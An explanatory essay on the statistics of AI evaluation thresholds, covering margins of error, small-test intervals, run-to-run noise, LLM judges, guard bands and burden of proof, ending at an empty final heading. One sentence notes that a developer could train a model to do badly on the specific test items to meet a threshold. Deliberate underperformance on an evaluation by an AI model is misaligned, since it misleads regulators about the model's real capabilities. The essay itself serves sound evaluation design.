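If a model always gets the same 45 of 100 items right, its benchmark accuracy is 45% with no margin of error, because running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is 45%, plus or minus almost 10 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "45%, margin of error zero" could easily mistake it for a statement about hacking tasks in general.

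Miller's formulas give the margin of error for generalized accuracy, because they treat the items as a random sample from a larger pool. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, confirms that the simple formula is valid for this purpose. The simple formula makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy.

AI 800-3 also tries out *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Instead of only averaging the scores, the analyst fits an equation that explains each answer by how able the model is and how easy the item is. In its simplest form, the equation is

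ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + d

where p is the probability that the model gets the item right, a is the model's ability and d is the item's easiness. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. It can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A model with a = 0 has a 50% chance on an item of average easiness (d = 0), a 73% chance on an easier one (d = 1) and a 27% chance on a harder one (d = −1). The analyst usually assumes that the values of d follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. To get generalized accuracy, she averages p over the whole curve, which also stands for items that nobody has written yet.

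NIST tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average, an average over repeated attempts and the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM had the narrowest.

GLMMs can also separate the two sources of chance. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid logic. They were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the logic task, but varied more between questions. If a single model scored 83% on both tasks, one attempt per question would give the same standard error on each, but repeated attempts would narrow the interval more on the logic task.

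On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for models. NIST suggests that the questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. A company that defines a threshold by success on "expert-level" questions therefore can't assume that those are the hardest ones for its model.

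The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, though a GLMM gives the analyst some ways to check them. For a pass–fail decision, the simple formula (with clustering where needed) seems the better default when there are plenty of items, because it assumes less and ignoring the extra information makes its interval wider. A developer who wants to use a GLMM should commit to it before testing. Otherwise, the developer could calculate both intervals and report whichever excludes the threshold.

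### What a legal threshold should refer to

A legal threshold should normally refer to generalized accuracy, since the test items matter only as evidence of what a model could do elsewhere. If the threshold referred to benchmark accuracy instead, an evaluator could shrink the margin of error almost to nothing by running the same 100 items repeatedly, without learning anything about other tasks. The model that always gets the same 45 items right would be certain to pass, but if its true rate is 45%, it has an 18% chance of reaching 50% on 100 new items. A developer could also meet the threshold by training a model to do badly on the particular items in the test.

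One advantage of benchmark accuracy is that everyone can agree on what it is. A court can establish how a model did on 100 named items, but "all hacking tasks of this kind" has no clear boundary. Miller describes the larger pool as hypothetical, and in practice people write test items instead of drawing them at random. A rule based on generalized accuracy therefore needs to define the pool, for example through a written procedure that a second team could follow to produce new items. If a model scored very differently on two teams' items, the procedure would be too loose to support a threshold.

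Sometimes a test includes every question the rule covers. For example, a developer may have to ensure that its model refuses to help make any of 30 listed substances, and the test may ask about all 30 in the wording the rule prescribes. Benchmark accuracy is then the right quantity, because there is no wider pool of questions. If the rule also covers other ways of asking, the wordings in the test are only a sample.

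### Tests with few items

All the intervals above rely on the *normal approximation*. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. Tests of advanced abilities are often that small, because good items are expensive to write.

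Researchers checked the normal approximation by simulation, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 tests. They counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer items. When the simulated questions came in clusters, intervals from Miller's clustered formula also contained the true rate too rarely on small tests.

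The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and the problem is much worse near 0% and 100%. If the true failure rate is 5% and the test has 100 items, coverage under the binomial distribution is only about 88%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate make the model look safer than it is, because a failure count that is low by chance also produces a small standard error. Limits on failure rates are often this low. Near 50%, coverage with 100 items is about 94%, so the approximation does little harm in the example of a 45% model and a 50% threshold.

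One alternative is the *Wilson interval*, which contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that candidate rate. The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. To get the simplest *Bayesian* interval, called a credible interval, the evaluator starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and then updates on the results.

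Suppose a model fails 2 of 20 safety tests, an observed failure rate of 10%.

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 3.0% to 30.4% |

A negative failure rate is impossible, but the upper end of the interval causes more trouble. If the limit is 25% and a model passes when its whole interval lies below the limit, this model passes only under the normal approximation. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 25% would fail 2 or fewer of 20 tests about 9% of the time, so the regulator's risk of passing it would be more than three times the 2.5% she expected. Under each of the other three methods, such a model could fail at most one test and still pass, which would happen 2.4% of the time.

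Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact one wider than necessary. That is reasonable for research, where average coverage matters most. For a danger threshold, the exact interval's guarantee may be worth the extra width, because it holds whatever the true rate is, which a regulator doesn't know. Bowyer and colleagues also deliberately avoid naming a number of items above which the normal approximation is safe. The better methods are just as easy to run and no worse on large tests, so evaluators have little reason to look for such a cutoff.

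A second set of simulations, in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), supports much of this. Arawjo tested methods on samples of 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass–fail score. For the difference between two models' scores on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations a simpler adjusted formula, the Bonett–Price interval, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives.

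Both studies warn against the *bootstrap*, a popular method in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the test results and measures how much their average varies. The method can't make up for a small sample because it only reuses the same few results. In Arawjo's simulations, the usual versions gave margins of error that were too narrow in almost all cases with fewer than 100 items.

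Arawjo built these recommendations into evalstats, a free program that chooses a method to suit the data. It does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cautious default for software that many people will use without checking. A regulator with only 10 results can still calculate an exact interval, but it will be wide.

### Borrowing information from other tests

Tests of AI agents are often very small, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) object that Miller's methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and propose *hierarchical Bayesian models*. These use the same kind of equation as NIST's GLMMs but add prior assumptions and several levels: attempts within items, items within subjects, and subjects within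 broader domains. The model uses results from all groups to estimate each one, which moves the estimate for a group with few results towards the overall average but hardly changes the estimate for a group with many. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

One of their examples shows that the method can also change what the overall score means. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated its success rates at 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains, at roughly two-thirds. With a threshold of 70%, Claude would pass on the plain average and fail on the hierarchical estimate, and more data would not remove the difference. A framework that sets a threshold for a combined score therefore has to specify how much each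 part counts.

Partial pooling is particularly risky for danger thresholds. Suppose a model is poor at most kinds of hacking and very good at one. Pooling lowers the estimate for that one kind towards the rest, most strongly when there are few results. Under the prior in the example above, domains differ from their average by only a couple of percentage points, but coding and reasoning turned out to be 37 points apart. Thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior, but 20 probably would not have been. Luettgau and colleagues argue in response to such worries that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can challenge it. That helps only if evaluators publish their priors and show how the verdict changes under different ones.

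Later work from the same project, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the hierarchical approach with resampling whole clusters. In an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Stability is useful, but an estimate can also be stable because it depends mostly on the prior.

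Regulators should not adopt the HiBayES rule, in which Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an old model gets 500 of 1,000 items right, with an interval of about 47% to 53%, and a new one gets 12 of 20 right, with an interval of about 38% to 78%. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent, even though the new model's true rate could easily be 70%. Running fewer items on the new model widens its interval and makes equivalence easier to show, so the rule creates an incentive to test less, as does the looser reading of the EU's "similarly safe" test.

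## Why does the same model score differently when the test is repeated?

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so its score changes even when the evaluator reuses the same items. On a test of 500 coding tasks, two runs typically differ by a point or two. Differences in prompt wording, computer memory and grading can move the score further, and repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't average out these effects.

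### Identical settings, different scores

The most thorough measurements are in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which tested three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two *scaffolds* (software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it) and at two temperature settings. Running each of the 12 combinations ten times gave 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of each combination's ten scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between its best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly warns against treating this range as universal, so evaluators should measure the spread on their own test.

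Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks at random among the likely ones, with a setting called *temperature* controlling how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so its output should be the same every time, but the scores varied at least as much as at the usual settings. For one combination the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though this may be chance, since ten runs give only a rough estimate.

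The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a long sum. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the order can depend on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. A difference in the last digit can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them at temperature 0. It recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which almost eliminated the differences in token probabilities. Outside evaluators who reach a model over the internet usually can't choose the arithmetic or the batch.

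One different token can change the result of a task. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens before their plans diverged. The first run planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second planned to look through the source code, searched the whole folder and solved the task. Long tasks give runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real web applications, found the most variation on tasks that involved several applications.

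Temperature 0 can also lower the score. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0 with the same scaffold. If a danger threshold were 25%, an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would clear a model that exceeds the threshold at its recommended temperature.

More capable models aren't necessarily steadier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. It calculated each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models mean little.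 The temperature was set to 0 where possible, but reasoning models don't allow that, so their results include deliberate randomness.

### Prompts and computers

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Some models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, although most still performed well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose. The researchers divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and capped the result at 1. The cap hides cases in which a paraphrase helps, and those matter for a danger threshold because a malicious user can try several wordings.

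If an evaluator uses the same prompt wording in every run, the wording's effect on the score is a systematic error that more runs can't reduce. Spreading the runs over several wordings requires no extra runs and shows how the score varies with wording.

The computer on which an agent works has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer. Its engineers kept the model and tasks the same and varied the memory and processing power in six steps, from the benchmark's recommended amounts as a strict limit to no limit at all. The score rose by 6 points in total, for two reasons:

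- Up to about three times the recommended amounts, fewer tasks crashed (2.1% instead of 5.8%), but the score hardly changed because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway.
- Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but has not measured the effect. Time limits and network speed can also affect scores. The company advises being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are documented and match.

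For a pass–fail decision, the memory and time limits are part of the test's definition. A strict limit may be appropriate for a reliability threshold if the agent will have the same limit in use. For a danger threshold, a strict limit would lead evaluators to underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

### More runs or more items?

Suppose an evaluator can afford more testing. She can run the model again on the items she has or add new ones. Which is better depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between items and how much from differences between attempts at the same item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and they add up to the total. For a test with n independent items and K runs on each,

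variance of the score = (between + within / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. "Between" is the variance of the success rates of different items. "Within" is the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) over the items, where pᵢ is the model's success rate on item i. If a model always solves half the items and never solves the others, all the variance is between items. If it has a 50% chance on every item, all of it is within items. Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra items reduce both. (If some items belong together, the between-item part needs a clustered standard error.)

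*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that the between-item share on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, ranged from 30% to 77% across models. The table applies these shares to a model that scores 45% on a 100-item test with a threshold of 50%.

| Between-item share of the variance | Standard error, 1 run per item | 5 runs per item | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
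| 30% | 5.0 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 3.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 77% | 5.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |

To conclude that the model is significantly below the threshold, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 2.5 points. She can't reach that with these 100 items, however many times she runs them. Running 500 different items once each takes as many attempts as in the middle column and gives a standard error of 2.2 points in every row.

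New items are always at least as good as repeats when they cost the same. For a fixed total number of attempts, the variance is (K × between + within) / total, so it never falls as K rises. But items for dangerous capabilities can be expensive to write. The most economical number of runs per item is then

K = √( (within / between) × (cost of writing an item / cost of a run) )

If the variance is split evenly between items and repeated runs of the same item, and an item costs nine times as much to write as to run, three runs per item is best. If between-item variance makes up 77% of the total, the formula gives 1.6, so the evaluator should run each item once or twice and spend the rest of the money on new items.

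Repeats are more useful if the question is only how two models compare on a particular set of items. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, nine runs per model are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. These figures don't apply to coding tasks in general. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the scaffold used in its training, and the spread between runs implies that about half the variance was within items. As an estimate for all tasks of this kind, its score therefore has a standard error of about 2.1 points after one run and still 1.6 after ten, even if the tasks are independent.

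Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the same team as the reliability study, asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers object that a single run can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones, and that only consistent failures are easy to target and fix. That is a good reason to run at least some items several times, particularly when a developer claims that a system is reliable. But if the decision depends only on the average score, NIST's approach is sound, and the money is usually better spent on new items.

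### One success, average success or success every time

Repeated runs also allow measures other than the usual average success rate. One is *pass@k*, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over the items. Another is *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task and so has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

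Two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested show how much the choice matters.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

With a threshold of 50%, DeepSWE-preview is below the threshold on average success but above it on at least one success in five attempts. Devstral-2 is above the threshold on average success but just below it on five successes in five, although 49.1% is too close to 50% to be a clear result. If a rule specifies only "50% of tasks", either model could be judged above or below the threshold depending on the measure, and a developer could pick the measure after seeing the results.

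An evaluator can't work out the other two measures from the average. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never. The evaluator therefore has to run each task at least k times. If she runs it more often, she can average over all the ways of choosing k of those runs. For example, if 2 of 10 runs succeed, 78% of the possible groups of five contain at least one success and none contain five successes.

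At least one success in k attempts is a suitable measure of misuse risk when an attacker can easily try again and can tell which attempt worked, as someone looking for a flaw in a program can. If one failed attempt would get the attacker caught, the average success rate is closer to the real risk. The threat should determine the value of k, because almost any model will succeed at something if k is large enough. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, similarly suggests running each test several times and rating a model by the difficulty level at which its success rate drops to a low bar such as 10%. Even at that rate, a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

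Success in all k attempts is a suitable measure when an agent must work every time, such as when a company lets it process refunds unsupervised. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. If a person checks each result before it takes effect, the average success rate may be enough.

Grading mistakes affect these measures more than they affect the average. If a grader has an independent 5% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, a task that the model always fails has a 23% chance of showing at least one success in five attempts.

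### When the grader makes mistakes

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly use another language model as the *judge*, for example to decide whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a model must fail no more than 25% of safety tests to pass, and its true failure rate is 30%. If the judge catches 70% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers, the measured failure rate will average 0.70 × 30% + 0.02 × 70%, or 22.4%. With 10,000 graded answers, the confidence interval extends less than one point either side, so the whole interval falls below 25% and the model wrongly passes.

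Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have also graded. Their test starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the limit and passes the model only if the evidence against that is strong enough. It has three steps:

1. The evaluator runs the judge on the human-graded answers and estimates the share of real failures it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags (the false positive rate, FPR).
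2. She converts the limit into the failure rate that this judge would report for a model exactly at the limit: FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit. In the example this is 19%, so a reported rate of 22.4% no longer passes.
3. She subtracts a margin for chance, and the model passes only if the judge's reported rate is below the result.

For a 5% risk of false clearance, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

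L(1 − L) / N + a² × TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀

where a is the original limit, L the converted limit, N the number of answers graded only by the judge, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-graded set. The first term covers chance in the large sample, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge.

Those two terms usually account for most of the variance. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 20%, and the test uses the same 25% limit, 100 human grades and 10,000 judge grades. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, the converted limit is 26.3% and the margin lowers it to 22.1%. The judge grades account for only about 3% of the variance behind that margin, so more human grades would reduce the margin, while having the judge grade another 90,000 answers would barely help.

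Using a poor judge can be worse than using none. With the 100 human grades alone, this acceptable model would pass about 27% of the time. Adding the good judge raises that to about 52%. Adding instead a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable answers lowers it from 27% to about 18%, despite the 10,000 extra grades. Feng and colleagues derive a formula to predict whether adding a given judge will be better or worse than using human grades alone.

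They tried the method on two collections of online comments labelled by people for toxicity or hate speech, and on a set of chatbot answers labelled for safety. False clearances stayed around the intended 5%, and good judges made it considerably easier for acceptable models to pass. However, the theorem limits the error rate to 5% plus an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, which is a weaker guarantee than the finite-sample control claimed in the paper's abstract. That extra amount matters most for rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 human-graded answers have a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the evaluator then can't estimate how many the judge catches. The paper suggests exact intervals as a possible remedy. The method also treats the human grades as correct and requires separate data for choosing the judge.

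*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that usually passed more of the acceptable models in the same experiments. It uses the human-graded answers to estimate the judge's average error and corrects the overall result for it, without modelling the two kinds of mistake separately. Arawjo built versions of nine common statistical tests this way. In simulations they kept false positives near the intended rate, whereas the same tests on raw judge scores often did not. High agreement between the judge and human graders did not prevent excess false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect.

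Prediction-powered inference seems better for the pass–fail decision because it makes fuller use of the same human grades. The method in *Noisy but Valid* is more useful beforehand, for deciding whether a judge is good enough and how many answers people need to grade. Both methods depend on choosing those answers at random from the test. If people grade only the easy cases, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and neither correction will be large enough.

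## Who should get the benefit of the doubt when a score is close to the line?

When a score is close to the threshold, the model's true rate could be on either side. The evaluator needs a rule that either clears the model unless the test shows it is dangerous or restricts it unless the test shows it is safe. On a test of 400 items, this choice changes the verdict for any model that scores within about four percentage points of the threshold. Statistical analysis can estimate how often each rule gives a wrong verdict, but the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on who controls the test.

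### Three decision rules for one test

Take the earlier example of a 50% danger threshold, but with 400 independent items instead of 100, so that the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The evaluator could use any of three rules:

- Score alone: she clears the model if it scores below 50%.
- Proof of safety: she clears it only if its score is significantly below 50%, which here means 183 successes or fewer (45.75%).
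- Proof of danger: she requires safeguards only if its score is significantly above 50%, which means 217 successes or more (54.25%).

The last two cut-offs are about 1.645 standard errors from the threshold, rather than the usual 1.96, because each rule limits only one kind of error and can put the whole 5% risk on one side. A model that scores 49% passes on the score alone and under proof of danger, but not under proof of safety.

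| Decision rule | False alarms at a true rate of 45% | False clearances at 50% | False clearances at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 2.5% | 48% | 2% |
| Proof of safety | 36% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Proof of danger | 0.01% | 95% | 36% |

Requiring proof of safety nearly eliminates false clearances of models at 55%, but more than a third of models at 45% get safeguards they don't need. Requiring proof of danger has the opposite effect. With a fixed set of items, moving the cut-off can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

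### Guard bands

Laboratories that check products against legal limits have the same problem and have standard terms for it. The main international guide is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), often called JCGM 106, from a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. It distinguishes the limit that the product must meet from the one that the measured value must meet. The distance between them is the *guard band*. In the example, the guard band is about 4 points wide, and it lies below the threshold when proof of safety is required and above it when proof of danger is required.

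In this vocabulary, false clearances are a *consumer's risk*, because the buyer ends up with a bad product, and false alarms are a *producer's risk*. The same guide, published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), lets users choose acceptance limits that balance the two risks.

The purpose of the test determines which side of the limit the guard band goes on. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a trade site's summary of guidance for analytical chemists, gives the examples of nickel in steel, where the priority is to be confident about accepting the product, and a banned substance, where the priority is to be confident about rejecting the sample. The second approach gives the tested party the benefit of the doubt.

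Smaller tests need wider guard bands. To keep the risk of false clearance at 5%, the band must be about 8 points wide with 100 items, 4 with 400 and 2.6 with 1,000. A rule should therefore specify the tolerated risk and have evaluators calculate the width from it. The EU code calls for an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't specify a tolerated risk.

### A 5% risk does not mean that 5% of cleared models are dangerous

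The error rates in the table give the chance of a wrong verdict for a given true rate. An evaluator who already has a score wants to know the probability that the model is dangerous given that score. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), who apply JCGM 106 to batches of items that each pass or fail, point out that official standards call both quantities "consumer's risk". They consider the first useful for designing a test and the second useful for interpreting the result.

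The share of dangerous models that pass can differ greatly from the share of passing models that are dangerous. Suppose that 90 of every 100 models submitted for testing have a true rate of exactly 50%, the danger threshold, and the other 10 have a true rate of 45%. Under proof of safety, about 4 or 5 of the 90 pass, along with 6 of the 10. About 41% of the cleared models are therefore at the danger threshold, even though the rule clears at most 5% of the models at that threshold. If 10 models were at the threshold and 90 were at 45%, the figure would be less than 1%. A regulator therefore needs to know what sort of models developers submit to judge how far to trust a clearance.

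### The choice of null hypothesis

In hypothesis testing, the analyst makes the same choice by picking a *null hypothesis*, a statement to be rejected only if the data would be surprising were it true. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is 50% or more under proof of safety, and that it is below 50% under proof of danger. The null hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt because the customary 5% limit applies only to the error of wrongly rejecting it.

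This can make a weak result look reassuring. A developer that reports its model "did not significantly exceed the threshold" has taken safety as the null hypothesis. If the model scored 53% on 400 items, that statement would be true, but it would also be true that the model was not significantly below the threshold. A report should therefore state the null hypothesis, and the framework should set it before the test.

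### Setting the rule by the cost of each mistake

Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with the costs of being wrong, provides a way to choose the cut-off. Let q be the probability, given the score, that the true rate is at or above the threshold. If the evaluator clears the model, her expected cost is q times the cost of a false clearance. If she requires safeguards, it is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Requiring safeguards is cheaper when

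q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false clearance)

The next table applies this to the 400-item test, treating all true rates as equally plausible beforehand.

| Cost of a false clearance, relative to a false alarm | Require safeguards when q exceeds | Score needed for clearance |
|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% | 54% or less |
| Equal | 50% | Below 50% (exactly 50% is a tie) |
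| 19 times | 5% | 45.75% or less |
| 100 times | 1% | 44% or less |

The first three rows reproduce the three decision rules. An evaluator who demands proof of danger at the usual 5% level therefore acts as if a needless restriction were 19 times worse than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. Few people would defend that ratio for a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but a developer can adopt it without noticing by using the default settings of a statistics program.

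Testing laboratories already use rules of this form. *LAB 48 Decision Rules* (2020), a British guidance document, includes examples in which the laboratory accepts an item when the probability of false acceptance is no higher than a stated maximum.

Another problem is that q depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. If she considered all rates equally plausible, a score of 49% gives q = 34%. If she expected a true rate of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because of earlier models of similar size, q would be 11%. If she expected 60%, it would be 70%. Göb and colleagues want these starting beliefs to come from accumulated test records or, failing that, from structured interviews with experts. A factory that has made the same part for years has such records, but AI evaluators rarely have many comparable models. A developer and a regulator could also reasonably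 start from different beliefs.

The formula also treats every false clearance as equally harmful. But a model at 50% is hardly more dangerous than one at 49%, and few thresholds are exact enough for the difference to matter. The most likely false clearances, those of models at or just above the threshold, are therefore probably the least harmful. An evaluator could allow for this by setting the accepted risk of false clearance for a model with a clearly dangerous rate, such as 55%, instead of for one at the threshold.

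In a law or safety framework, the formula is probably most useful for setting the tolerated risk of false clearance. A hypothesis test can then apply that limit without requiring people to agree on starting beliefs. Judging how bad each kind of error would be involves values as well as estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that even the choice of which type of criterion to use for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint.

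### A middle zone

The evaluator can also give three verdicts instead of two. She clears the model if it scores 45.75% or below, requires the full safeguards if it scores 54.25% or above, and calls anything in between undecided. A model with a true rate of 45% would then pass 64% of the time and be undecided 36% of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would be undecided 90% of the time, which is reasonable because the evaluator can't tell from the test which side of the line it is on.

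The evaluator could respond to an undecided result with more testing. But if she discards each undecided result and starts again with 400 new items, a model whose true score is exactly 50% will eventually pass half the time. She has to combine the results under a rule that accounts for the extra chances to pass.

Developers could also respond to an undecided result with provisional safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample document from an organisation that tests advanced models, suggests giving access only to vetted users at first and widening it as monitoring results come in. METR presents these steps as a way to release a model whose risk the developer has already found acceptable, but they would also suit an undecided model. Under the sample framework, the developer may proceed only if the measured risk is "sufficiently below" the unacceptable level,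 which the draft doesn't quantify, so the developer doesn't get the benefit of the doubt.

A framework could also use a second kind of middle zone, like the one in nuclear regulation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This zone covers a range of actual risk, so it would remain even if everyone knew the risk exactly. The zone in the example exists only because the test is imprecise, and it narrows as the number of items grows.

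A middle zone still needs a default rule for what the developer may do during the extra testing and for what happens if the money runs out before the result is clear.

The US Supreme Court has had to decide how to treat borderline IQ scores. The Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability, and Florida refused to hear further evidence of disability from any prisoner who had scored above 70. In Hall v. Florida (2014), the Court struck down that rule because an IQ score represents a range. A score of 71, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 66 to 76. Under the ruling, a score inside the margin of error falls in a middle zone where it does not prove disability, but the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, such as how well he copes with daily life. In December 2025 the Court heard argument in a harder case, Hamm v. Smith, about a prisoner with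 five scores between 72 and 78. If the errors were independent and each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the average of 74.6 would have a 95% interval of about 72 to 77, which excludes 70. But averaging does not remove errors that the tests share, such as those from outdated scoring norms, and the same is true of averaging scores from similar AI evaluations.

### Precaution and its price

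The argument for requiring proof of safety is simple when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. A developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack or recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

However, false alarms become more likely when a model has to pass several tests. Suppose a model has a true rate of 45% on each of five independent tests with a threshold of 50%. If the evaluator requires proof of safety, the model would pass all five only 11% of the time, compared with 88% if the evaluator goes by the score alone. A false alarm may do little harm if failing means extra monitoring. But if failing means withholding the model from people who would use it to find software flaws before attackers do, that causes harm too, and the evaluator has to include it when judging how bad a false alarm would be.

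Requiring proof of danger gives developers an incentive to use small, imprecise tests, as does the looser reading of the EU's "similarly safe" criterion. A model with a true rate of 60% would avoid the safeguards less than 1% of the time with 400 items, but 68% of the time with 40. Requiring proof of safety instead gives the developer of a safe model good reason to pay for a larger test, because a model with a true rate of 40% would pass about 99% of the time with 400 items but only 32% with 40.

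Doubt should probably count against whoever decides how much testing to do. Developers mostly run their own evaluations, which is a reason to require proof of safety. If a regulator runs the test, that rule could penalise a developer for the regulator's small budget, so the developer should be able to pay an independent evaluator to test more items. Neither requiring proof of safety nor requiring proof of danger protects against poor elicitation, which lowers the score in both cases.

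### How the rule affects what developers submit

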